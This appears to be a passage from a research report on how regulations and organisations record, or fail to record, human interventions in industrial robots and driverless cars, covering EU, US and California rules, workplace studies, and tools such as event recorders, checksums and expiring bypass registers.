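A factory that substantially modifies a machine must assess its conformity, declare that it complies and keep the technical documentation for at least 10 years. These duties are expensive, which gives factories a reason to conclude that a change was not substantial, or to avoid asking. A factory that uses a robot without substantially modifying it is not an "economic operator" under the regulation, a term that covers manufacturers, their representatives, importers and distributors. The penalties that member states had to introduce by October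 2026 apply only to economic operators.

### Factory robots in the United States

ISO 10218:2025 is the current international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot as a product, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the tool, the cell and the safeguards. Part 2 is mainly for integrators, the companies that design and install robot systems. The United States has adopted both parts as R15.06-2025. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

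The standard treats safety settings differently from ordinary program values. Speed limits, space limits and similar settings need protection against unauthorised changes, and users need a way to identify the active configuration. The checksum that OSHA recommends monitoring can identify it, but cannot show who made a change or whether anyone tested the result.

A person must deliberately select automatic or manual mode, and access to the selection should be limited, for example by a key or code. These rules restrict who can change the mode, but they do not create a record of every selection.

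After installation, the documents describe the cell as the integrator delivered it. If a company changes the tool, layout or safety settings beyond what the original risk assessment covered, somebody has to assess and validate the changed cell. The standard relies on the company to recognise when a change requires this, and does not provide for sending the new assessment to an authority.

OSHA has no regulation specifically for robots, so it relies on general rules, including those on machine guarding and lockout. It can also use the "general duty clause", which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised serious hazards. A voluntary standard such as R15.06 can help OSHA show that an industry recognised a hazard, so it can matter legally even where no rule mentions it.

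The lockout rule requires employers to have written procedures and to inspect each one at least once a year. The employer must certify that each inspection was done, identifying the machine, the date, the inspector and the employees included, but does not have to record each lockout or each failure to perform one. At Ajin, the car parts plant where Regina Elsea died, one operator changed welding tips four or five times a day. Over 250 working days, that would be at least 1,000 changes for each annual inspection.

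Workers may make minor tool changes and adjustments during production without lockout if the work is routine, repetitive and integral to production, and if the employer provides other effective protection. An employer that misapplies this exemption may consider an entry permissible and see no reason to investigate it.

Otherwise, US employers mainly record harm. Those covered by OSHA's record-keeping rules must log work-related injuries that need more than first aid and keep the logs for five years. Employers must report a death within eight hours, and an amputation, loss of an eye or hospital admission within 24 hours. If a worker bypasses a gate and leaves the cell unharmed, the bypass does not appear in these records.

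### NHTSA's crash reports

Harm also triggers federal reporting on driverless cars. NHTSA's Standing General Order, amended for the third time in 2025, requires companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. They must report the more serious crashes within five days and include less serious ones in monthly reports.

The order made Tesla's three remote-driving crashes visible, but it does not cover remote sessions that end without a crash.

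The 30-second window works well when a person grabs the wheel at the last moment, because the automated system was driving shortly before, but it fits remote driving less well. If a remote operator steers a stuck car for a full minute before hitting a post, the company could argue that the automated system was not in use during the 30 seconds before the crash. Tesla did report its three crashes, so they are not evidence that anyone has exploited this weakness in the rule.

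### How California replaced disengagement reports

California used to require companies testing automated cars to report disengagements, which came much closer to a record of overrides. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required it. Companies therefore had to report when a test driver took over to prevent a collision, even if nothing was broken.

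On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules without this requirement. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports did not provide meaningful safety insights and that they included precautionary and routine interventions. Companies had asked for a measure that would spare them the burden of reporting deactivations unrelated to safety.

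A good argument for the change is that a regulator that judged companies by how often their drivers take over would encourage drivers to wait too long. Two companies could use identical software, but one might tell its drivers to take over at the first doubt while the other tells them to wait. If the first company's drivers take over 100 times and the second's take over 20 times, the more cautious company looks five times worse.

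However, the old definition was narrower than the DMV's description of it, since it covered a deactivation only if there was a failure or a safety need. Individual reports can still be useful even though comparing companies is a problem. A hundred precautionary takeovers at the same junction would suggest that drivers distrust the car there, and some of those takeovers may have prevented a crash.

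Companies must now report cases in which a test driver takes over because of what the rules call a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The California DMV's *Express Terms*, a draft from January 2026, defines this as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving, including when the system's performance is degraded or inhibited.

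Three hypothetical takeovers show the difference. The company must report a takeover if the test driver takes the wheel because a sensor failed, but not if the driver is avoiding a street parade that the car could have handled. If every component is working but the car drifts towards a cyclist, the company must report the takeover only if the drift counts as degraded performance. The company makes that judgement first, and the DMV may never learn of takeovers the company classified as precautionary.

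The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes new requirements for companies to report vehicle immobilisations and hard braking, as well as more information about collisions and the miles their vehicles travel. Some provisions took effect immediately and others follow in stages. According to the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, the exact duties depend on the type of permit and whether the vehicle requires a driver.

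### Remote staff in the California rules

California now distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving much as SAE J3016 does. A remote assistant advises the car, while a remote driver controls its motion in real time. The January draft also requires a remote driver to hold the right class of licence for the vehicle.

By these definitions, a Waymo agent who marks a lane as closed is a remote assistant, while a Tesla operator who steers a stuck car would be a remote driver. The rules set training and qualification requirements for both roles, and the California DMV applies them to vehicles in both testing and commercial service.

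The reports on immobilisations could reveal some remote work, but probably not most of it. They cover only vehicles operating without a driver, and the definition of an immobilisation depends on "manual intervention". The *Final Statement of Reasons* includes in this term a person driving a vehicle that has manual controls and a remote driver supporting one that has none. Its examples do not include advice from a remote assistant. During the San Francisco blackout, more than 96% of the long stops that Waymo counted ended with the car driving on by itself. A measure based on manual intervention might therefore miss most such stops.

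The required data recorder has a similar limit. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* describes a device that records the status and operation of the automated system's sensors for the 30 seconds before a collision. This record would help investigators reconstruct what the car detected, but it may not include the question the car sent to an agent or the agent's reply. If there is no collision, there is no such period to record.

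Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car commit an apparent traffic violation can issue a notice to the manufacturer, even if there was no crash. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. Inside Global Tech also lists traffic violations among the things manufacturers may have to report themselves. The DMV can then request more information, which could include the instructions a remote agent sent to the car.

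### Five interventions under these rules

The table applies these rules to five interventions, on the assumption that any European machine went on the market after 20 January 2027 and that the driverless car operates in California without a driver on board. In the last case, a worker uses a spare actuator to make an open gate appear closed.

| Intervention | Rule requiring a record | Who holds the record | Does a regulator see it? |
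|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting a warehouse vehicle after a nuisance stop | EU: possibly the one-year record of the decision to stop, with no clear duty to record the reset. US: none | EU: not specified. US: the company, if it keeps one | EU: on reasoned request. US: no |
| Giving a car a correct remote answer | No duty to report the answer to NHTSA or in California's listed measures | The company, if it logs the session | Only if it asks |
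| Giving a car a wrong remote answer, without a crash | NHTSA: none. California: possibly a report of any traffic violation that results | The manufacturer | It may see the violation, but not necessarily the answer |
| Lowering a detection threshold | EU: evidence of the change, at least for safety software. US: no specific law, though R15.06 covers safety settings | EU: not specified. US: the company | EU: on reasoned request. US: only in an inspection or investigation |
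| Bypassing an interlock for ten minutes | None in the EU or US unless someone is hurt | Usually nobody | Only if an inspector discovers it or an injury leads to a report |

Of the five, European laws and standards best cover the lowered threshold, because it leaves a digital trace that a machine can collect without anyone's cooperation. A factory could find such changes by comparing the log with its list of approved changes.

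Laws and standards cover the bypassed interlock worst, although it can expose a worker directly to a moving robot. Bypassing it with a spare actuator changes no software, so a log of software changes would not show it. The Machinery Regulation requires guards that are not easy to bypass, and ISO 14119 helps designers estimate how tempted workers will be to bypass them. But if a worker still bypasses one for ten minutes, neither results in a record of it. A control system that checks whether the gate ever opens during a shift could detect a permanent bypass but might well miss a short one.

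The two remote answers show why a rule based on outcomes reveals so little about the quality of answers. If a company gave 10,000 answers, of which 9,990 were correct, nine were wrong without consequences and one led to a crash, NHTSA would receive one report. It could not tell from that report whether the company's agents had made ten mistakes or a thousand, or how many questions they had answered. In the Austin school bus case, the public learned of a wrong answer because the bus had cameras, rather than from a required report by Waymo.

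### Gaps in the text and gaps in enforcement

Most of the missing records in the table would still be missing if every company obeyed every rule, because the rules don't require them. No law requires factories to log resets, so more inspections would not produce those logs. NHTSA's order does not cover remote answers, so larger fines would not make companies report them.

Some of these omissions are sensible. Requiring a report for every reset would produce millions of trivial entries and take staff time away from fixing robots. There is less reason to leave out wrong answers from remote staff, because companies that already audit their remote sessions could report the number of errors and the number of sessions audited without sending regulators every conversation.

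The Commission could use its delegated acts to narrow the European gap. It could require logs to show whether a person or the machine initiated a change, and specify who stores the data after sale. Requiring factories to review the logs would be harder, because the Machinery Regulation governs products rather than daily work. Member states could impose that duty through their workplace laws.

Enforcement gaps arise where a rule applies but nobody checks compliance. An EU authority that needs a reasoned request to see a machine's log must first suspect a problem, but the log may contain the only evidence of one. In California, an officer can issue a notice only for a violation they observe, and the DMV relies on companies to classify takeovers honestly. Random audits could address both problems. For example, the DMV could examine the recordings of 200 takeovers that a company classified as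 precautionary and count how many involved a malfunction.

A stricter rule would have made little difference at Ajin. The lockout rule already covered entry into the robot cells, and an OSHA inspector had toured the plant three months before Elsea's death without seeing a violation.

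## Why do organisations fail to notice interventions their rules cover?

Organisations miss many interventions because the people who make them solve the immediate problem and have little reason to tell anyone. A report can take longer than the fix, may bring blame, and often reaches someone who cannot remove the cause. Sometimes managers know and let the practice continue, as some did at Ajin.

The best evidence on how organisations miss these interventions comes from two studies of hospital nurses, neither of which involved robots. Researchers have also spent long periods with people who look after robots at an airport, a Danish hospital and a university laboratory. Their fieldwork confirms some of the mechanisms found in the nursing studies, but the others are still applied to robots only by analogy.

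### When the fix works

Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, watched 26 nurses for 239 hours at nine hospitals, eight of them chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. They saw 194 failures, about one every 74 minutes. Of these, 28 were errors, such as forgetting to give a patient any medication for a whole shift. The other 166 were what they called problems, in which something a nurse needed was missing or something was in the way.

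In 93% of the problems, the nurse did what was needed to carry on, without telling anyone or looking for the cause. One nurse who ran out of clean linen at night took some from another unit, including extra sets for colleagues, which could leave that unit short. Tucker and Edmondson classed the other 7% of responses as steps towards removing the cause, a lenient category that included any attempt to draw attention to the problem.

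The nurses worked hard and cared about their patients. Nine of the ten the researchers followed for a full shift stayed afterwards without pay, for 45 minutes on average. Seven of nine said they found it gratifying to get around an obstacle and continue caring for a patient. Because a successful fix felt like good work, they didn't think to report it.

A nurse without linen and a technician with a stalled vehicle are both short of time and can solve the problem themselves in minutes, and the cause often lies in another department. But a robot usually logs its own stops, whereas missing linen leaves no record. Nurses also have a patient in front of them and a professional ethic of coping. The 93% is therefore not an estimate of how many robot interventions go unreported.

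### Engineers who discount their own help

People who build robots can also come to see their interventions as too ordinary to mention. Xu and Hauser (2024), in *Accomplishing Robotic Autonomy*, describe a year of fieldwork in a university laboratory. They made 45 visits of two to five hours each, followed two projects involving 16 engineers, and interviewed seven of the engineers.

One team was teaching a humanoid robot to pick up a hammer-like object and put it in a box. The code did not keep the robot steady, so an engineer braced its heel with his feet during each test. Because the robot had a short reach, the team also marked the floor and table with coloured tape so they could put everything in the same place each time. A record of whether the object landed in the box would have left out both the bracing and the tape.

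Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, a later essay by one of the two researchers, reports that the engineers thought little of such work. One called it tinkering and "not that impressive at all". Most attempts failed, and the team saw no point in telling outsiders about failures. When a four-legged robot lost the connection to its control system, two engineers laughed that there were thirty possible causes.

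The team also kept its help out of view in a video of the humanoid cooking instant noodles. Off camera, an operator controlled the robot with a virtual-reality headset, and colleagues opened the packet and poured the water. The video's title disclosed that the robot was teleoperated. Xu and Hauser interpret the engineers' choice to stay out of view as a way of caring for the robot, whereas the essay focuses more on who loses credit and who escapes accountability.

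The fieldwork covered one laboratory, and nothing suggests that the laboratory's rules required engineers to log such help. The study is good evidence of how people learn to discount interventions, but not of how they break a reporting rule.

Researchers call this kind of work invisible labour, work that a system depends on but that people overlook or don't credit. Ekbia, Nardi and Sabanovic (2015), in *On the Margins of the Machine*, object that media and academic accounts of robots leave this labour out. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), an overview of research on labour and computing, notes that it may become visible only when something breaks down. Only six papers in the review by Porfirio and colleagues, including Riek and Irani's on robot wranglers, describe wrangling as backstage work, done out of the public's sight although the robot is in public.

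In *Patchwork* (2023), Fox, Shorey and colleagues introduced a more specific term, patchwork, for the human labour that fills the gap between what an AI system is supposed to do and what it actually does, including calibration, troubleshooting and repair. They based it on observation and interviews at two US workplaces that deal with waste. In *AI and Essential Labor* (2021), Spektor, Rodriguez and colleagues found that machine problems at a recycling plant were so frequent that the plant ran about one extra day a month to make up for the lost time. A manager can see that day on the schedule without seeing the individual repairs behind it.

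Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025) blames designers who assume a low-status job is simple, then build systems that can't cope with its complexity. Workers compensate, for example by mopping up the water that floor-cleaning robots spill at an airport. If an employer thinks of this mopping as ordinary cleaning, nobody will count it as an intervention in a robot's work.

### The time a report takes

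Tucker and Edmondson estimated that nurses lost 33 minutes of every eight-hour shift to failures that their hospitals could have removed. At the rate they observed, each failure took only about five minutes, which hardly seems worth a report. Together, these losses leave nurses less time to pursue causes, so the same failures return.

An invented example shows why a report may not be worthwhile for the person who writes it. Suppose a gripper fault stops a robot three times a week for each of ten workers, and each stop takes two minutes to clear. A report takes eight minutes to write and has a one in 20 chance of leading to a repair. The worker who writes it can expect to save 3 × 2 ÷ 20 = 0.3 minutes a week, and so needs about 27 weeks to recover the time spent writing. The ten workers together can expect to save 3 minutes a week, which recovers that time in under three weeks. Each worker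 is still better off, at least for the first six months, if a colleague writes the report.

Workers also learn from what happened to earlier reports. One nurse told Tucker and Edmondson that colleagues used to suggest changes but had stopped bothering because nobody seemed to listen.

Something similar happened when a US airport introduced four floor-cleaning robots. *Stories from the Frontline* (Kang and Fox, 2022), based on a 20-month study of the introduction, reports that only one or two shift managers had received dedicated training, so janitors had to radio them whenever a robot malfunctioned. One janitor thought this created unnecessary work and wanted to deal with the robots himself. Another complained that the robots added ten minutes to the daily routine.

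Some staff worked around the breakdowns themselves by removing a robot's scrubbers or emptying its water tank. The robot could then keep moving and disinfect the floor with ultraviolet light, but it no longer washed the floor. Administrators received daily activity data, but if those data covered only the robot's route, the run would have looked normal.

### Records that miss the action

Even when staff record an intervention, the form may not show what they did. The best evidence comes from hospital barcode scanners. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine, and software compares both with the prescription. If something doesn't match or won't scan, the nurse can override the software and give a reason.

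Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied barcode scanners for medication at five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They observed and interviewed nurses, attended staff meetings, helped analyse how the process could fail, and examined a month of override logs from four of the hospitals. Nurses had overridden the software in 10.3% of the about 308,000 administrations of medicine that the logs covered.

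For roughly three quarters of these overrides, the log recorded only that something would not scan, so a smudged label looked the same as a faulty scanner. The hospitals therefore had a good count of overrides but knew little about what caused most of them.

Other workarounds did not appear as overrides. Some nurses attached copies of patients' wristband barcodes to doorframes, carts or their own belts, and scanned those instead. The software could then record a correct identification although nobody had checked the patient's wristband. Similarly, a spare actuator in a gate switch can make an open gate register as closed. *I know I shouldn't but …* describes nurses who gave medicines from a printed list and signed them off in the electronic record before or afterwards, so the recorded times may also be wrong.

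Koppel and colleagues identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes, including flat batteries, chewed wristbands and computer carts too large for patients' rooms. They did not measure how often the workarounds harmed anyone. The scanners were useful despite the workarounds. Over a year, 23,828 warnings at four of the hospitals apparently led staff to switch to a different medicine or patient.

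A barcode scanner is like a robot's safety function in that it can block an action, it often does so when nothing is wrong, and the user can bypass it in seconds. The scanner's log also prompted users for a reason, so a company whose robot records only that it stopped has even less information than these hospitals had.

People can also avoid a report by deciding that the event doesn't qualify. The review *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* describes a study in which nurses avoided having to report errors by redefining what an error was. Companies that test driverless cars in California could do the same by classing a takeover as precautionary. Adding a category to the form may not be enough either, since Tesla has used the remote-operator entry in its crash reports inconsistently.

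### Blame, and managers who already know

Speaking up can damage a worker's reputation. Of the nurses Tucker and Edmondson interviewed, 70% believed their manager expected them to handle daily disruptions alone. Asking for help was likely to make them look incompetent. For 42% of the problems, nurses turned to people they were close to rather than the people best able to fix the cause. One nurse who reported a colleague's mistake to another unit began by saying she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

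At the airport, Kang and Fox first interviewed administrators, managers and the robot maker's staff, but found that these interviews largely missed the janitors' experience. They then held workshops with 16 janitors in a storage room rather than the break room, which was within earshot of the managers' offices. The janitors soon began listing near misses, including one in which a robot nearly hit a passenger who had stopped suddenly to look at a phone. The workshops show how much janitors' reports depend on who asks and where, though they don't prove that the janitors had been afraid to tell their managers.

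In other cases, managers already know about the interventions, as DGUV's survey found for bypassed safeguards. Koppel and colleagues found that hospital committees routinely discussed workarounds to the scanners and that the vendors knew about many of them. The researchers suspect that some workarounds had become accepted as best practice, in which case their study would have missed them.

They attribute the inaction partly to faith in the technology, a culture of getting the job done, and oversight split across many departments. Factories may have a simpler reason. A manager who ignores a bypassed gate keeps the output without approving the risk, but a written report would force that manager to stop the machine or approve its use in writing.

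### Several organisations, each with part of the picture

Four groups shared responsibility for the airport's robots. A county authority set priorities, airport administrators decided when the robots ran, and a contractor employed the cleaners and their managers. The maker supplied the robots for free and used the airport to test new hardware and early versions of its software.

A senior shift manager, who had received more training on the robots than anyone else in the cleaning team, showed Kang and Fox a maintenance checklist from the administrators. He circled five of its 14 tasks because nobody had trained him to do them. He also didn't know when the maker updated the software remotely, or whether it had dealt with the faults his staff had pointed out. The janitors had wrongly assumed that the maker's technician would look after the robots.

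The contractor's staff knew where the robots spilled water, while the maker knew which software they were running. If an update caused a new kind of stop, neither alone could easily have traced the stop to the update. A factory can have the same problem when the robot's maker, the integrator that designed the cell, the owner and a maintenance contractor keep separate records.

Responsibility can also be unclear among one employer's own staff. In *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*, Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021) studied MiR vehicles that pulled carts through the basement of a Danish hospital. In May 2020 they interviewed 26 employees, including 16 kitchen staff whom the robots were meant to relieve of heavy work. Eight of the 16 felt they couldn't rely on the robots, so they did the robots' tasks themselves.

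The porters shared the narrow corridors with the robots but gained nothing from them. Frustrated workers sometimes switched the robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. The kitchen staff could see each robot's position on a tablet, but when one stopped, they couldn't be sure whether it had a technical fault or somebody had interfered with it.

An organisation would learn little about either group's behaviour from a fault log. When a kitchen worker pushes a cart by hand, the robot has no fault to record, and its idle time may look like a lack of demand. When a porter switches a robot off, the log may record the loss of power but not the reason for it.

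### Targets that reward a clean record

Targets could make this worse, although this is mostly inference. Suppose a company ranks two warehouses by how few interventions they record per 1,000 trips. Over 1,000 trips, staff at the first intervene 50 times and record 40, while staff at the second intervene 100 times and record 10. The second warehouse ranks higher even though its vehicles need twice as much help. If bonuses depend on the ranking, the manager of the first warehouse has a good reason to want staff to record fewer interventions.

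California's disengagement reports created a similar incentive for companies that test driverless cars. Seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff step in, perhaps partly because they feared unfavourable comparisons, though they gave other reasons as well.

Public demonstrations reward the appearance of autonomy more directly. Just Tech describes a race in which four engineers accompanied a humanoid robot. Two held a frame in case the robot fell, and two steered it. The camera operator filmed only the robot, and the crowd applauded when it crossed the line. At the airport, many janitors concluded that the robots were out during the day just for show. Administrators who have promised passengers the latest technology may not welcome a detailed count of its failures, but Kang and Fox don't establish that anyone suppressed one.

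### How much of the evidence comes from robots

| Mechanism | Evidence from robots | What rests on analogy or inference |
|---|---|---|
| The fix works, so nobody reports it | Engineers in one laboratory dismissed their own help | How often this happens |
| Reporting takes too long | Airport janitors complained about having to radio managers | How much time a report costs compared with a fix |
| The form misses the action | Tesla's entries in NHTSA's crash reports | How well companies' internal forms work |
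| Workers fear blame | Very little | Nearly all of it, mainly from nurses |
| Managers tolerate the practice | Ajin, where supervisors watched workers skip lockout | How common this is with robots, since DGUV's survey covers all machinery |
| Several organisations share responsibility | The airport | Factories with separate makers and integrators |
| Targets reward few recorded interventions | Arguments about California's disengagement reports | Whether targets actually change what staff record |

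Split responsibility and tolerance have the most direct support, because researchers or investigators documented them around working robots. The hospital studies give much better measurements of how often people stay silent. A comparable robot study would have to observe every intervention during a shift and then check which ones reached the company's records.

### Who takes the blame when oversight fails

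If nobody records routine rescues, investigators may learn about the operator's role only after a rescue fails. Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones* compares an operator in this position to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, and this protects the technological system.

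Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' errors, although automation had shaped what the operators could see and do. The Uber operator in Tempe fits the description only partly, because she was also streaming a television show.

Missing records can make this unfairness worse. If earlier operators rescued a robot a hundred times without recording it, the next one who fails to rescue it looks unusually careless. Workers who expect such blame have another reason not to report their own interventions.

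In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies and concludes that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies can therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can point to the human check instead of showing that the system works. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight is effective.

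His argument is about government decisions, so applying it to robots is an analogy, though it seems a close one. Unrecorded fixes make an unreliable robot look reliable, and its owner can then cite the human supervisor as a further reason to trust it.

One reply is that holding a named person responsible can deter carelessness. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found some support for this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Participants in a simulated flight task made fewer errors from relying on an automated aid when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. The personal lock in a lockout procedure uses the same principle.

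Oversight can also catch errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow a computed risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong. Supervisors with some experience also generally helped the robot in Jiang and colleagues' simulated tunnels.

These replies show that human oversight can work, but a company would still need evidence that its own supervisors catch errors. They also suggest that personal responsibility is reasonable when workers have enough control over the machine. A worker with a personal lock can keep a machine from starting, while an airport janitor who can only radio a manager has much less control. Making that janitor responsible for the robot would mostly give the airport someone to blame.

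## How can interventions be recorded without discouraging necessary ones?

Companies can record most interventions automatically and ask staff only for what a machine cannot detect, which is usually why the person intervened. Staff can then act first in an emergency and explain afterwards. Many of the tools for this already exist, but nobody seems to have tested whether they reduce accidents with robots.

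### Event recorders

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for it. The recorder stores time-stamped sensor readings, motor commands, the motors' actual positions and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording does not affect how the robot behaves. Once the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest.

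Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) tried out such a recorder in a staged accident, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. Volunteers played warehouse staff, one of whom wore an exoskeleton, a powered suit that helps with lifting. Two other volunteers, who did not know the script, investigated by interviewing the witnesses and examining the recorded data.

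The investigators found two accidents. In the more serious one, a box fell on the wearer's face and hurt him. Every reading had dropped to zero at that moment, so the investigators correctly concluded that the suit had lost power. In the other, a colleague fell during a scuffle and accused the wearer of pushing him. The data showed no arm movement, but a fault that day had kept the recorder from capturing data from the suit's muscle sensors, so the investigators could not be confident whether the wearer had pushed him.

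A recorder also has to keep its data long enough. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds. The warehouse vehicle with the higher detection threshold touches something about once every 63 days, so even a 25-hour recorder would probably have overwritten the technician's change before the next contact. The draft standard also has no dedicated field for a changed setting or a human takeover, although manufacturers can add their own fields. Companies therefore need to keep a separate log of changes for much longer.

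New UN rules require automated vehicles to carry a similar device, a data storage system (UN News, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, it should store the times when automated driving starts and stops, the vehicle's fallback responses, and more detailed data around events such as collisions. A proposed amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs would add images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after such an event. The Waymo car that passed the school bus in Austin hit nothing, so it might not have triggered the detailed recording.

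### Linking a takeover to its cause

A log that records only what a robot did can miss a change in who controlled it. *An Open-Source da Vinci X/Xi Instrument Module for Laparoscopic Surgery Research* (2026) describes a research device that logs when a surgical instrument's electrical energy switches on or off. The device labels each change as caused by a foot pedal, the software or a takeover. If a person presses the pedal while the software already has the energy on, the device logs a takeover even though the output stays the same.

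The device counts the lost log entries it detects, but it cannot detect every loss. It also records commands rather than the energy that reaches the patient. With the generator the developers tested, holding down two pedals and then releasing the first causes a fault that cuts the output until the person releases both. An investigator who relied only on the commands could wrongly conclude that the instrument was active.

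*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends storing what triggered a takeover, what the robot proposed, what it did and how the attempt ended. It also recommends marking the periods before, during and after human control. A run counts as assisted even if the robot finishes the task alone after the takeover. With such records, developers would not mistake an operator's rescues for the robot's own successes.

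Investigators also need to know whether a person could have stepped in. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a paper on the oversight of AI agents, argues that a list of permitted actions cannot establish this. The log must include who had the authority to intervene at that moment and how much time they had. In the Uber crash in Tempe, for example, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. A log entry saying only that the operator did not respond to the alert would be true, but it would not show that there was almost no time to respond.

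### Comparing running settings with approved ones

Checksums like those OSHA recommends monitoring can reveal a changed safety setting. MiR's *Safety configuration file* lists seven checksums for one of its pallet vehicles: one for the safety controller and two for each of the three scanners. A technician checks them by connecting to the vehicle with the scanner maker's software and comparing the values by hand.

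This can also be automatic. ABB, another robot maker, lets a robot's program read the checksum. ABB's staff instructions require a technician to mark the configuration "validated" after testing it, and a responsible person to mark it "locked" after approving the result. A warning appears if someone runs the robot in automatic mode with an unlocked configuration.

A checksum covers only the settings used to compute it. In *Get safety configuration unique identifier via script*, a thread on Universal Robots' forum, a customer asked whether the robot's checksum would change if somebody altered a separate area scanner. The answer was no, because the robot does not read the settings of external devices. MiR's seven checksums would probably not reveal the technician's change either if the threshold belongs to the navigation software.

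A company can find unrecorded parameter changes by storing the approved value of every parameter and having a program regularly read the running values and list the differences, such as "detection threshold: approved 1.5, running 2.0". *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends logging parameters throughout a run, because supervising a robot is stressful and people can study the data more calmly later. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) concerns hiring software, but its questions about recording a modification also suit robots: who initiated and approved it, exactly when it was made, which components changed, and what the system's state was before and after.

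Each method misses something that another can catch:

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Event recorder | What the robot sensed and did shortly before an accident | A setting that someone changed weeks earlier |
| Takeover log with causes | When control changed hands, and why | Help that bypasses the controls, such as nudging an object into reach |
| Safety checksum | Any change to the settings it covers | Which value changed, and any setting outside its scope |
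| Comparison with approved values | Each value that differs | Physical changes, such as a heavier gripper or a spare actuator in a gate switch |

### Matching approval to the risk

If a new display language needs the same form as a new braking limit, staff have a good reason to skip the form. A company could instead use three levels of change control:

- **Log only:** changes that cannot affect how the robot moves, such as the display language.
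- **Review the next working day:** changes to navigation settings within limits that engineers have already tested.
- **Test and approve first:** changes to safety functions, and any change outside the tested limits.

The limits at the middle level hold only for the configuration the engineers tested. The drone studies found that values that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so even a small second change may need a new test.

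Stopping a robot should never need approval. Some urgent actions reduce protection, such as moving an arm with the gate open to free a trapped person. A company can authorise staff in advance to take such actions, then review each one within a day. Otherwise the worker has to choose between breaking a rule and leaving someone trapped. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that human intervention offers little protection if operators lack the information, time or authority to use it. Approval after the fact is a poor way to handle changes that reduce protection just to keep production going, because people are exposed to the extra risk until the review.

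### Bypasses that expire

Process plants such as refineries sometimes have to bypass a safety device to test or repair it while the plant is running. Under IEC 61511, their international safety standard, they may continue operating only if substitute measures reduce the risk enough. They keep a register that lists each temporary bypass with its owner, substitute measure and expiry time.

The 1988 disaster on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, shows why the next shift needs this information. During the day, workers removed a pump's safety valve for maintenance and filled in the paperwork. The night shift never saw the paperwork and started the pump without knowing the valve was missing. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died.

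In a robot cell, an entry might allow a bypass of the gate switch until 4 p.m. so that a technician can watch the gripper. It would list the shift leader as the owner, and a low speed limit and a colleague at the emergency stop as the substitute measures. The expiry works best if the controller enforces it by stopping the robot at 4 p.m., since people can easily ignore an email. If staff renew the same bypass five times, the cell probably lacks an operating mode the work requires, and the company should redesign the cell.

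### Reports without blame

Automatic logs cannot capture everything, so companies still depend on people's accounts. Aviation has the best-known way of encouraging people to give them. In 1974, an airliner hit a hill near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. A crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier and reported it to their employer, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

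NASA has collected aviation safety reports since 1976 and removed the names. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within 10 days. Accidents and crimes are excluded.

Denmark adopted a law in 2001 that protected aviation staff who reported incidents promptly and penalised those who did not. In the first year, reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 to more than 900, according to their employer. The increase is strong evidence that fear of punishment had kept controllers from reporting incidents, but it does not show that flying became safer.

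The American rule would not protect the warehouse technician, who changed the threshold on purpose. A company that wants to hear about such changes has to promise more than leniency for honest mistakes. For example, it could promise not to discipline anyone who reports a changed setting or a bypass by the end of the shift, unless that person has ignored an earlier warning about it.

### The lowered sensitivity, step by step

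These tools could work together in the warehouse:

1. At 3:10 a.m., the technician raises the threshold from 1.5 to 2.0. The vehicle logs both values, the time, the login and the recent stops, without anyone having to type.
2. The screen asks for a reason and offers "loose wrap", "dust or glare", "don't know" and "later". Answering takes about five seconds.
3. The software accepts the value until the shift ends at 6 a.m., because it is within the tested limits. As a substitute measure, it lowers the vehicle's top speed. The register names the technician as the owner.
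4. A program compares the running settings with the approved ones and adds the difference to the maintenance team's list. The safety checksums have not changed, so nobody has altered the scanners that protect people.
5. At 6 a.m., the threshold returns to 1.5 unless the next shift's leader renews the change.
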